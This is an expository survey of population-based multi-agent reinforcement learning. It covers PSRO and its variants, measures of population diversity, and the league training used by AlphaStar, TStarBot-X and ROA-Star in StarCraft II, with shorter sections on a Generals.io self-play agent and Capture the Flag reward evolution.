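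The guarantee also doesn't cover how long the process will take. Even in rock-paper-scissors, the pool must include every strategy, and the survey cites a 2024 proof that double oracle can need exponentially many rounds in games with several moves and hidden information. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any solver that uses only the payoffs within the pool, and any number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In some of these games a single strategy is an equilibrium, and a solver with information about the full game could reach it in at most three rounds.

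Zhang and colleagues therefore propose training several candidate policies per round. They estimate how exploitable the pool's safest mixture would be with each candidate added, and keep the candidate with the lowest estimate. Their method approximated equilibria in several benchmark games in far fewer rounds than earlier versions of PSRO.

PSRO converges in theory, but it isn't always the best choice in practice. In Leduc Hold'em, Lanctot and colleagues found that PSRO reduced exploitability faster at first, but neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. They think this is because neural fictitious self-play learns an average strategy for each situation, while PSRO only mixes whole policies. However, PSRO won more against weak fixed opponents.

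### Colonel Blotto and differentiable Lotto

Balduzzi and colleagues, who separated games into transitive and cyclic parts, tested PSRO on two games about dividing limited resources, in which cycles are very common. In Colonel Blotto, often used as a model of electoral competition, two players secretly divide their coins among several areas. Whoever puts more coins on an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game.

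The experiments used ten coins and three areas. With these numbers there are 66 possible allocations, and it is easy to find cycles among them:

- (5, 5, 0) beats (4, 3, 3) by winning the first two areas.
- (4, 3, 3) beats (2, 6, 2) by winning the first and third.
- (2, 6, 2) beats (5, 5, 0) by winning the second and third.

An agent in this experiment is a policy that outputs an allocation, and the oracle is a reinforcement learning algorithm.

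Differentiable Lotto is a smooth game related to Blotto, so gradient ascent can serve as the oracle. Nine customers sit at random points in a square. Each player places several servers on the plane and divides one unit of mass among them. Each customer divides its attention among both players' servers, with most going to the closest. For each customer, a player scores the attention its servers receive, weighted by their mass, minus the same quantity for the opponent. Each player's servers must keep a fixed average distance from their centre.

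### Comparing populations

In a game full of cycles, it makes little sense to ask which single agent is strongest. Balduzzi and colleagues instead compare whole populations by imagining a game between two managers, who each pick an agent from their own population to send into a match. Let A be the table of payoffs between the populations P and Q, and let p and q be equilibrium mixtures for the two managers. The relative population performance of P against Q is the first manager's average payoff:

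v(P, Q) = pᵀAq

Suppose one manager has only rock and paper, while the other has all three moves. The first manager does best by sending rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. The second sends paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. The first manager then loses a third of a point per round on average because of the missing scissors.

Under this measure, a population that can reproduce every mixture available to another does at least as well against any third population. Adding agents therefore never makes a population worse, even if each new agent loses to some of the old ones. Scores between individual agents give no such guarantee. In a game where ratings decide who wins, the measure compares only the best agent on each side.

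Two populations can tie on this measure and still differ in how well they exploit an opponent's mistakes. In the disc game from the previous section, an equal mixture of three evenly spaced agents is unbeatable whatever their distance from the centre. But each agent beats the next by only 0.009 at a distance of 0.1, compared with 0.87 at a distance of 1. Against an opponent who always makes the same mistake, the outer trio can win ten times as much as the inner one.

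To capture this difference, Balduzzi and colleagues define the effective diversity of a population as

d(P) = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ max(φ(wᵢ, wⱼ), 0)

where φ(wᵢ, wⱼ) is agent i's score against agent j and pᵢ is agent i's weight in the population's own equilibrium. The formula adds up how much the agents with positive weight beat one another. It gives 0.003 for the inner trio and 0.29 for the outer one. If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight and the diversity is zero, however many unusual ways the others have of losing.

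### Training agents on their strengths

The inner trio also shows how training against a Nash mixture can stall. The equal mixture of the three agents is already an equilibrium of the whole disc game, so no new policy can beat it on average, and PSRO stops without finding the outer agents.

Whether this is a problem depends on the aim. A developer who only wants a policy that nobody can exploit needs nothing more. Balduzzi and colleagues, however, wanted a population that covers all the main strategies in a game and plays each one well. They point out that adding a move that always forces a tie would make an equilibrium trivial to find in any game but leave all the interesting strategies undiscovered.

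Their alternative is the rectified Nash response. In each round, every agent with positive weight in the pool's equilibrium gets a successor, which trains only against the opponents that the agent already beats or ties, in proportion to their weights. Each successor in effect specializes in its predecessor's strengths. Rock's successor, for example, gets better at beating scissors and doesn't train against paper.

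In the disc game, training agents against the opponents they lose to makes the population lose its variety. In a trio of agents, the one at (1, 0) beats the one at (−0.5, 0.87), and the gradient for beating it by more is (0.87, 0.5), which points away from the centre. The agent at (1, 0) loses to the one at (−0.5, −0.87), and the gradient for losing by less is (−0.87, 0.5), which points inwards. If all three agents train against the opponent they lose to, rock becomes more like scissors, scissors more like paper and paper more like rock, so the population shrinks towards the centre.

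Balduzzi and colleagues compared four methods: self-play, PSRO with equal weights, PSRO with Nash weights, and the rectified version. They ran 1,000 games of Blotto and 500 of Lotto, and gave every method the same number of calls to the oracle. The rectified version outperformed the other three across a wide range of budgets in both games. The equal and Nash weights performed about the same, and self-play came last.

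But this comparison put self-play at a disadvantage, because it counted only self-play's final agent, while the other methods could choose from their whole pools. When the researchers kept every self-play agent and counted them as a population, self-play still came last in Lotto, though by less. In Blotto it slightly beat PSRO with either equal or Nash weights. It seems that self-play had found useful Blotto policies and that its main weakness there was discarding them.

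The results also do not show how close any population came to an equilibrium, because relative population performance only compares the populations with one another. A population can beat the other three and still lose to a strategy that none of the four methods found.

### An equilibrium that the rectified version misses

*Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) constructs a game in which this happens by adding a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors. The fourth strategy wins 2/5 of a point against each of the other three, so always playing it is an equilibrium.

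Starting from rock, the rectified version adds paper and then scissors, just like ordinary PSRO, and the pool's equilibrium is one third each. Rock's successor then trains against an equal mixture of rock, which rock ties, and scissors, which rock beats. Rock earns 1/2 against this mixture and the fourth strategy only 2/5, so the best reply is rock again. The same holds for paper and scissors. No new policy enters the pool, so the process ends, even though the fourth strategy would win 2/5 against any mixture of the pool's policies. Ordinary PSRO trains against an equal mixture of all three moves. Each of them earns 0 against that mixture, while the fourth strategy earns 2/5, so PSRO adds the fourth strategy in the next round.

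The counterexample follows Balduzzi and colleagues' verbal description, but their pseudocode uses a slightly different formula, which scores the successor against the whole mixture and counts the successor's losses as zero. Rock then scores 1/3 and the fourth strategy 2/5, so this version would find the equilibrium. But if the fourth strategy won 0.3 per round instead of 2/5, it would still be an equilibrium, and both versions would miss it. Any rule that ignores losses can overrate a specialist with large wins and large losses compared with a policy that wins a little against everyone.

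The failure also occurs in other games. In experiments by McAleer and colleagues, the rectified version rarely converged in randomly generated games and never reached low exploitability in Leduc Hold'em. This doesn't contradict its success in Blotto and Lotto, where the researchers measured something else. The rectified version is good at producing a varied set of specialists, but a developer who needs a safe policy shouldn't rely on it.

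Later methods are designed to produce variety while still counting losses. For instance, *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) keeps the ordinary reward for playing against the Nash mixture. It adds one bonus for behaving differently from the existing policies and another for a pattern of wins and losses that no mixture of those policies could reproduce.

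Pipeline PSRO trains several policies at once, mainly to save time. The lowest policy in the pipeline trains against a mixture of frozen policies, and each policy above it trains against a mixture that includes the unfinished policies below it. When the lowest policy stops improving, it joins the frozen pool, and the next policy, already partly trained, takes its place. The lowest policy always finishes its training against frozen opponents, so the method keeps PSRO's guarantee. In Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, Pipeline PSRO won an average of 71% of its games against four existing programs.

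### Cheaper training and machine-written solvers

Training a new policy for every player in every round takes most of the resources PSRO uses. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) record one set of games in which all players follow the current mixture, then train each player's new policy on the same recordings.

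This worked well in Kuhn poker, a tiny game in which the recordings cover every situation. In Leduc Hold'em it stalled, because players who follow the current mixture seldom try the moves that a better policy would need. The most successful remedy was to have each player spend part of the time following the policy it was training. With this change, the method came close to the accuracy of ordinary PSRO with half as many training games. It used half as many because the two players shared one budget of games, whereas ordinary PSRO gives each player a full budget.

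Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek also prove a bound on the error that the extra exploration introduces. If players explore with probability δ, the oracle's replies are within ε of the best, and payoffs span a range of R, then no player can gain more than ε + 2Rδ by deviating from the final mixture. The method performed best in their experiments at δ = 0.5, where the bound is ε + R. Since no player can ever gain more than R, the bound is uninformative at this setting, and the evidence for the method is experimental.

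Other researchers have started to automate the design of the solver. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, which keeps a collection of programs and has a language model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite the better ones. They started with a solver that weights every policy equally and scored each new version by the exploitability PSRO reached with it in four small games.

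The resulting solver was complicated, so the researchers removed its parts one by one. Several parts made no difference or slightly hurt performance in games outside the training set, so the researchers wrote a much simpler solver by hand. It takes each policy's payoff against the current mixture and subtracts the average payoff of all policies in the pool. It adds up these differences over many steps and gives weight only to policies whose total is positive. The replicator equation also compares each variant with an average, but that average counts common variants more heavily.

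Both the original and the simplified solver ranked in the top three on all 18 games in the full comparison and had the lowest exploitability on 12. Li and colleagues used exact payoffs and exact best responses throughout, which limited them to fairly small games, and they report results from a single AlphaEvolve run. It is still unknown whether the solvers keep their advantage when the oracle is a neural network that has to learn its responses.

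Language models can also take over the oracle's job. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), they generate the policies themselves.

### How Darwinian is PSRO?

A policy's payoff in PSRO depends on which other policies are in the pool, and adding one can change which policies do well, as adding scissors did for rock. The pool also holds many policies at once, but only the newest ones learn, and the rest serve as fixed opponents.

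A policy's weight is the probability of drawing it as an opponent. The weights resemble the shares of variants in a population, and Lanctot and colleagues used the replicator equation as one of their solvers. They simulated it on the payoff table, with a minimum share for every policy so that none could die out. But each policy exists only once in the pool, whatever its weight. PSRO does not need differential copying, in which successful policies are copied and unsuccessful ones are deleted.

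PSRO deliberately departs from natural selection by keeping strategies that are no longer in use. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues trace some of its ideas to research on co-evolution, in which populations of programs evolve against each other. Those populations tended to lose traits that had stopped being useful and then needed them again later. Researchers responded by building archives, including a "Nash memory" that stored the strategies needed for an equilibrium. PSRO's pool is also an archive, so rock can return after its weight falls to zero.

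Inheritance is also optional. A developer can train every new policy from scratch, in which case its predecessors affect it only as opponents. The rectified version is closer to reproduction, because every agent with positive weight gets a modified successor and agents with zero weight get none. But the original agents stay in the pool, and an agent with a large weight gets no more successors than one with a small weight.

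Developers can also use the solver to influence what the competition rewards without changing the rules of the game. New policies trained against a Nash mixture have to do well on average against opponents that are hard to beat. Training them only against opponents their predecessors already beat favours policies that get even better at beating those particular opponents, even if they are weak against others.

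## StarCraft II: AlphaStar's league and its exploiter agents

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies on a map they can only partly see. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player choses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. A typical game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from around 10²⁶ possibilities.

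Strategies counter one another in cycles. For example, an early attack often beats a player who has put everything into economic growth, a strong early defence beats the attack, and economic growth beats a player who overspends on defence. Plain self-play could therefore keep cycling through the same strategies. PSRO prevents this, but in its basic form it trains new policies one round after another, and a strong StarCraft II agent takes weeks to train. DeepMind instead trained a league of agents at the same time and regularly added frozen copies of them to a shared pool.

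### The January 2019 version

DeepMind's January 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* describes the first version of the league. Every agent started from a network that had learned to imitate human players. New agents then branched off from existing ones, and the originals stayed in the league as frozen opponents.

To keep the league varied, DeepMind gave each agent its own objective. One agent might have to beat a specific competitor, while another might have to beat a range of competitors and build more of a certain unit. These objectives and the probabilities of meeting each opponent changed during training.

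Early in the run, agents favoured risky surprise attacks, such as rushes with photon cannons, which are fixed gun towers. Later agents dropped these attacks for other strategies, such as training extra workers to strengthen the economy.

The league ran for 14 days. DeepMind then drew agents from its Nash equilibrium to play two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won both series 5–0. But the games were limited to one map and to Protoss, which was not TLO's usual race. The agents could also see everything their units saw at once, while human players had to move a camera. MaNa later beat a prototype that had to move the camera and had trained for only seven days.

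### Main agents and exploiters

For the final version, DeepMind replaced the individual objectives with three fixed roles (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). The league had three main agents (one for each race), three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Training them for 44 days produced almost 900 frozen players.

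The main agents are the ones DeepMind intended to use. An exploiter is an agent trained to find weaknesses in particular opponents, whether or not it plays well in general. Main exploiters target the main agents, and league exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat.

| Agent | Opponents in training | When it adds a frozen copy to the league | When it resets |
|---|---|---|---|
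| Main agent | 35% self-play, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | every 2 billion steps | never |
| Main exploiter | the current main agents, or their past versions if it is losing badly | when it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | every time it adds a copy |
| League exploiter | all past players | when it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | with 25% probability when it adds a copy |

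Self-play here means games between the current main agents of all three races. If a main agent has no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to practise against, the remaining 15% of its games are self-play as well. Two billion steps took about half a day.

A reset returns an exploiter to the network that imitates human players. For example, a main exploiter might discover an early attack that the main agents defend badly. The attack can work even if many other players could stop it, because the exploiter never plays them. Once the exploiter wins more than 70% of its games against all three main agents, a frozen copy of it joins the league, and the main agents practise against it until they can defend. Meanwhile, the exploiter starts again from human-like play, which makes it more likely to find a different weakness than to refine the old attack.

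In PSRO's terms, a main exploiter approximates a best response to the current main agents, and a league exploiter approximates one to a mixture of the whole pool. But the main agents keep learning and new copies keep joining the pool, so the exploiters' opponents change during training. A main exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games against the current main agents gets little useful feedback, so it plays some of its games against their past versions, which are easier to beat.

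### Choosing opponents by win rate

With the equal weights of fictitious play, a strong agent would waste most of its games on opponents it nearly always beats. AlphaStar instead uses prioritized fictitious self-play, which chooses opponents according to the agent's win rate against them. If x_B is the probability that agent A beats frozen player B, then A meets B with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C)

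where the sum runs over all the candidates C. The function f decides which opponents get priority. Vinyals and colleagues used two versions:

- f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ favours the opponents that A finds hardest to beat. A larger p concentrates the games more heavily on them.
- f(x) = x(1 − x) favours opponents at about A's own level. Main exploiters used it, as did main agents that were struggling.

The table shows how an agent would divide its games among three opponents, taking p = 2 as an example.

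| A's win rate against the opponent | Equal weights | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The first weighting, which was the default, matters most when a counter-strategy is strong but rare. Suppose an agent beats 99 of the 100 players in the pool 95% of the time, but beats the last one, an exploiter, only 10% of the time. With equal weights, the agent meets the exploiter in 1% of its games, so learning to beat it half the time would raise the agent's average win rate by only 0.4 percentage points. If learning this also lowered its win rate against everyone else by half a point, the agent would do better to ignore the exploiter.

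Under (1 − x)², the agent meets the exploiter in 77% of its games, and still in half of them once it beats the exploiter half the time. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as approximately maximizing the agent's worst result instead of its average. But an agent may spend most of its time losing to opponents far above its level, so the researchers also needed the other weighting.

These weights also depend on how many players use a strategy, unlike the equilibrium weights in PSRO. Ten identical exploiters together get ten times the weight of one, whereas in a Nash mixture they could share the weight of a single exploiter. The league has no proof of convergence like those for fictitious play and PSRO, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

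### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a smaller setup, with Protoss agents on one map and a limit of 10 billion training steps. They first compared ways of choosing opponents in a league with only main agents. The last column of the table gives the agent's win rate against whichever past version of itself it did worst against, averaged over the run.

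| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced strong agents quickly, but they forgot how to beat some of their own past versions. Training against past versions prevented forgetting but slowed learning. Mixing the two gave fast learning without the forgetting. The mixture's Elo rating was only 21 points above that of self-play, so this benefit is hard to see from ratings alone. Prioritizing harder opponents raised the rating by 130 points compared with weighting opponents equally, but made almost no difference to forgetting.

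The main agents' rating rose further, from 1,540 to 1,693, when main exploiters joined the league, and to 1,824 when league exploiters joined as well. Relative population performance, for which two managers each pick an agent from their own pool, rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

These gains may be somewhat overstated. Vinyals and colleagues calculated the ratings using a set of agents that included 20 league exploiters from the full run, which gave an advantage to main agents that had trained against exploiters. Each exploiter in the full league also needed as much hardware as a main agent.

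### The role of human games

Human games mattered even more than exploiters. The imitation network learned from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and Vinyals and colleagues then refined it on 16,000 games won by very strong players. During reinforcement learning, they penalized all agents for departing from the imitation network's choices. Main agents also sometimes received a summary of a strategy from a human game, including the first 20 buildings and units, and earned extra reward for following it.

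| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from it | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

For comparison, a program that never acts has a rating of 0, the game's built-in "very easy" opponent has 418 and its "elite" opponent has 603, so an agent that learned without human games was worse than the very easy opponent. When training started from human play, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the rating already reached by imitation. Most of the further gain came from keeping the agents close to human play throughout training.

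Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will play worse at first because it doesn't know how to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build aircraft and fight well with them. Competition can reward a good air strategy once some agent plays it reasonably well, but it does little to get an agent to that point. Much of the variety in the strategies that AlphaStar's league refined came from human players.

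### Did the league go in circles?

Vinyals and colleagues checked for cycling by calculating the Nash equilibrium of the league's players at each point in the run. Most of the weight stayed on recent players, whereas in a cycle old players would regain weight when their strategies became useful again. Player 40, for instance, entered the equilibrium when it joined the league on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer players completely dominated it.

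In a tournament among the players, about 3,000,000 trios that included at least one exploiter formed a rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. Only about 200 such cycles consisted entirely of main agents. Main agents were roughly a third of all players, judging by how often they added copies, so if cycles had been spread evenly, around 100,000 would have involved only main agents. Exploiters kept finding cycles in StarCraft II, but newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

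Both tests cover only strategies that some player in the league had found, so Vinyals and colleagues also trained opponents outside the league to follow 17 hand-picked strategies, including an attack with cannons and an early switch to aircraft. The main agents beat more and more of these opponents as training went on.

Meanwhile, the main exploiters' performance fell. Vinyals and colleagues take this as another sign that the main agents were becoming more robust, but it could also mean that the exploiters were getting worse at finding the remaining weaknesses.

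### Results against human players

DeepMind tested the three main agents on Battle.net, the official online service for StarCraft II, under stricter conditions than in the exhibition matches. The agents had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. They reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. These ratings put them above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the highest division. The imitation networks alone had averaged 3,699, above 84% of players.

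The agents played under anonymous accounts against opponents chosen by the service. The ratings therefore fairly measure AlphaStar's strength against players who haven't prepared, but they don't test how well it would do against someone who kept looking for its weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. They stopped an earlier round of testing because players had worked out which account was AlphaStar's.

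AlphaStar's recorded games show some weaknesses. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), who later built a rival system, point out in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds photon cannons near the opponent's base. They also noticed that AlphaStar rarely sent units to scout, so it often lacked information about its opponent's plans. A cannon rush was one of the hand-picked strategies in DeepMind's own tests, and agents in the January league had often used similar attacks early on. Evidently, better average results against trained opponents did not guarantee a good defence against people using one of the same strategies.

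### TStarBot-X: when exploiters can't keep up

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues at Tencent (2020) tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with far less computing power. Their league generated game data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and learned from it at 1/30 of the rate. To save resources, they trained only Zerg agents and used a single map.

The initial league closely copied AlphaStar's design, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The agents kept improving but became less varied. In several runs, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a few kinds of unit.

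Han and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the resets. AlphaStar's exploiters had enough computing power to start again from the imitation network and catch up with the main agents within a day or two. On Tencent's hardware, the same number of steps would have taken more than ten days. But if the exploiters trained for less time, they were too weak to threaten a main agent that never reset, and the gap widened as training went on. Tencent's imitation network was also weaker than DeepMind's, so each reset set an exploiter back further.

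Han and colleagues therefore designed new kinds of exploiter:

- A specific exploiter starts from one of six imitation networks, each refined on human games with a particular unit or strategy.
- An evolutionary exploiter doesn't go back to the imitation network. At each reset, it continues from whichever past evolutionary exploiter has the best win rate against the main agent.
- An adaptive evolutionary exploiter continues from a past exploiter that wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, choosing the one closest to 50%. It considers only exploiters that have no successor yet, and starts again from its initial network if none qualifies.

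The evolutionary exploiter is the closest of these to natural selection, because each successor comes from the most successful variant. But when its training periods were too short, it filled the league with strong exploiters that all used similar strategies, which abruptly changed the main agent's estimates of its chances of winning. The adaptive version gives more lineages a chance to develop and supplies opponents close to the main agent's level. In Han and colleagues' final league, all eight exploiters followed this adaptive rule, and six of them started from the specialized imitation networks.

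In week-long comparisons, the new exploiters used a much wider range of units than those in the AlphaStar copy. Their league was only slightly stronger overall, but its main agents were clearly stronger. This supports the idea that varied opponents make the main agents more robust, even if the opponents are not much better.

The full run lasted 57 days and produced 583 players. The main agent beat two players from the Master division 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1, though it didn't have to use a camera. These results also reflect other changes, including a few hand-written rules about which units counter which. The largest improvement came from a penalty for straying too far from the main agent as it was about 12 hours earlier.

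The collapse of the copied league shows mainly that AlphaStar's design depends on its scale. But AlphaStar may have had a mild form of the same problem. Han and colleagues reviewed its final Zerg agent's games against human Zerg players and found that it built almost only the same four units. They also observed that DeepMind's main exploiters rarely caught up with the main agents later in training, and suggested that the computing power would have been better used elsewhere.

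### ROA-Star: exploiters with assigned strategies

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, trained their own copy of AlphaStar's league for ten days and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They suggest that free exploration stops working once the main agent is strong, because there are too many strategies to search and few of them still win.

Their system, ROA-Star, narrows the search by giving most exploiters a strategy from a human game to follow until the next reset. Half of the resets produce an explorative exploiter, which starts from the imitation network and learns a strategy that the main agent has not yet managed to carry out accurately. It tends to find gaps in the main agent's strategic knowledge. Another 30% produce an exploitative exploiter, which starts from a copy of the current main agent and specializes in one of that agent's most successful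 strategies. It tends to reveal weaknesses in how the main agent controls its units. The remaining 20% produce ordinary AlphaStar exploiters.

The explorative exploiters needed a different reward. AlphaStar rewarded an agent according to how closely its buildings and units resembled those in the human game. An exploiter could earn much of this reward by building an unusual strategy's common units without the few that made it work. Huang and colleagues instead rewarded each correct item up to the first mistake, and trained the exploiter directly towards the item it had missed. They tested both methods on six rarely used strategies. With AlphaStar's reward, exploiters never completed the sequence of buildings and units. With the new method, exploiters that had built everything else correctly went on to build the last item between 50% and 80% of the time.

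ROA-Star also trained its agents to infer what the opponent was building and rewarded them for scouting. The table compares how main agents from ROA-Star and the AlphaStar copy performed after ten days against all players from both leagues.

| | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against the most difficult opponent | 1% | 44% |

The difference is moderate on average but much larger in the worst case. At least one player in the two leagues beat the AlphaStar copy almost every time, while none did much better than break even against ROA-Star. ROA-Star's exploiters were also more varied. They scored 0.229 on a measure that approaches zero when many players use nearly the same strategy, while the AlphaStar copy's exploiters scored 0.002.

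A shorter experiment helps separate the causes. After five days, the main agent in the AlphaStar copy won 6% of its games against its hardest opponent among the other versions' main agents. The new exploiters raised this to 21%, the training in inferring and scouting raised it to 19%, and the two together raised it to 50%. Assigning strategies to exploiters at random gave 12%, so part of the benefit came from choosing the strategies well. A league seems to find more weaknesses when its exploiters' strategies are well chosen, but an agent also seems to need information about its opponent to use what it learns from the exploiters.

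The AlphaStar copy trained for less time and with much less computing power than the original, so the comparison does not show how the original would have done. Still, it suggests that robustness may not be the only reason the performance of AlphaStar's main exploiters fell.

Huang and colleagues also tested how well the final agent did as human opponents became familiar with it, which DeepMind had not done. Three professional Protoss players each played 20 games against it, in two sessions a week apart, and could study recordings of their games during the breaks. ROA-Star led all three at first, but its win rate fell as the players learned more about it. It finished 12–8 against one player and 10–10 against the other two.

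Huang and colleagues conclude that the players did not find a strategy that could beat the agent consistently. The 20 games support that conclusion, but the decline suggests that a rating based on games with unprepared strangers would have overstated how well the agent plays against someone who studies it. In two short matches against herO, then the second-ranked Protoss player in the world, the agent won three games and lost two.

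### Is a league necessary?

Versions of AlphaStar's matchmaking are still in use. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) describes an agent that practises against scripted programs and frozen copies of itself, using prioritized fictitious self-play to choose among the copies. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies this method much as Vinyals and colleagues did, on the grounds that an agent learns little from opponents that are far too weak or too strong.

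Other recent leagues get their variety from opponents that developers choose in advance. The agent in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) faces its own past versions in 75% of races and one of 20 fixed policies in the rest. Four of these policies learned only to finish laps quickly and ignore other racers. They create situations the agent would not encounter in self-play, where all the opponents behave similarly.

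*AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker program against strong past versions, a longer record of its own checkpoints, and hand-written weak players with typical human styles. The goal is to win more from weak players than an equilibrium strategy would. AlphaStar's exploiters, by contrast, learned to exploit other agents only as a means of removing weaknesses from the main agents.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent without a league. Generals.io is a simpler real-time strategy game than StarCraft II, in which players expand their territory on a grid and try to capture the opponent's base. The agent played only against its current self, used no human games, and was rewarded only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it ranked first in all ten weekly standings during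 two months on the game's public ladder. It also beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

Straka and colleagues did keep a kind of memory. The agent they deployed used a running average of the parameters from roughly the last thousand training iterations:

θ̄ₜ = 0.999 θ̄ₜ₋₁ + 0.001 θₜ

where θₜ is the list of parameters after iteration t and θ̄ₜ is the average. After the early stages of training, this average always beat the latest version, by 65 Elo points on average. Straka and colleagues suggest that it smooths out abrupt changes and retains ways of dealing with opponents that the latest version no longer meets. Averaging the parameters presumably works here because the networks are successive versions of one another and differ only a little. The average never served as a training opponent, so it could make the final agent steadier but could not stop the training itself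 from cycling.

Researchers have found similar results in other games. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) presents Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego that combines self-play with search during the game. It beat the most decorated human Stratego player in history by a large margin and needed far less computing power than earlier attempts. Straka and colleagues also cite experiments by Rudolph and others, who found that a carefully tuned policy gradient method with a simple regularizer matched or outperformed PSRO and neural fictitious self-play in standard games with hidden information.

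These results show that an agent can become superhuman in some complex games without a league, but not whether a league would have helped, because Straka and colleagues did not train one for comparison. Their agent won 22–1 against an earlier Generals.io program that had used a population of three models, but the two also differed in their networks, rewards and use of human games. Generals.io may also have fewer strategies than StarCraft II that an agent can discover only with help, since it has a single kind of army unit and no races. The best human players had hundreds of games to look for the agent's weaknesses, but an exploiter trained to do so might still find some that they missed.

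## Capture the Flag: a population whose reward weights evolve

Each agent in AlphaStar's first league had its own objective, which changed during training. DeepMind had tried a related idea half a year earlier on Capture the Flag, a team game in the first-person video game Quake III Arena. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents together and let the agents' rewards evolve along with their skills (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). *Science* published a later version in 2019.

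Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. A player scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it home while their own team's flag is in place. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their own base. The agents see only the pixels on their own screen and can't communicate.

### Two objectives

Each agent chooses about 4,500 actions per game, but the game has only one result. An agent rewarded only for the result learned nothing. Part of the difficulty is that the training method discounts future rewards by 1% per step, with 15 steps per second. A win one minute away therefore counts for about a ten-thousandth of its value, so most actions get almost no credit for it.

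Jaderberg and colleagues instead rewarded agents for 13 kinds of event during the game. The table shows Quake's default points for these events and whether the agents' own rewards for them started out positive or negative.

| Event | Quake's points | Agents' starting reward |
|---|---|---|
| The player captures a flag | 6 | positive |
| A teammate captures a flag | 5 | positive |
| The player tags an opponent who has the flag | 2 | positive |
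| The player picks up a flag, returns one, or tags an opponent without the flag (three events) | 1 each | positive |
| A teammate picks up or returns a flag (two events) | 0 | positive |
| An opponent tags the player, with or without the flag (two events) | 0 | negative |
| The opponents capture, pick up or return a flag (three events) | 0 | negative |

Each agent p has its own list of 13 reward weights, w_p, which start at random sizes between 0.1 and 10. The agent learns by gradient to maximize

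J_inner = E[Σₜ γᵗ w_p(ρₜ)]

where ρₜ is the event at step t, w_p(ρₜ) is the agent's weight for that event, and γ = 0.99 is the discount. A second, slower process adjusts the weights to maximize

J_outer = P(agent p's team wins)

The gradient never uses the result of the game, and the slower process uses nothing else.

### Copying and mutation

The slower process is population-based training. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) to tune hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that gradient descent does not adjust.

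"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" illustrates the method with a two-parameter model whose true score is 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), which is highest when both parameters are zero. Training follows the gradient of a substitute, 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²), where h₀ and h₁ are hyperparameters. Suppose two copies of the model start at (0.9, 0.9). The first has h = (1, 0), so it shrinks only θ₀, and the second has h = (0, 1), so it shrinks only θ₁. Each gets stuck at a true score of 0.39. But if the second model copies the first one's parameters and then tries hyperparameters that put weight on θ₁, it can shrink θ₁ as well and approach 1.2. The gradient never uses the true score, but copying whichever model has the higher true score moves both towards the maximum.

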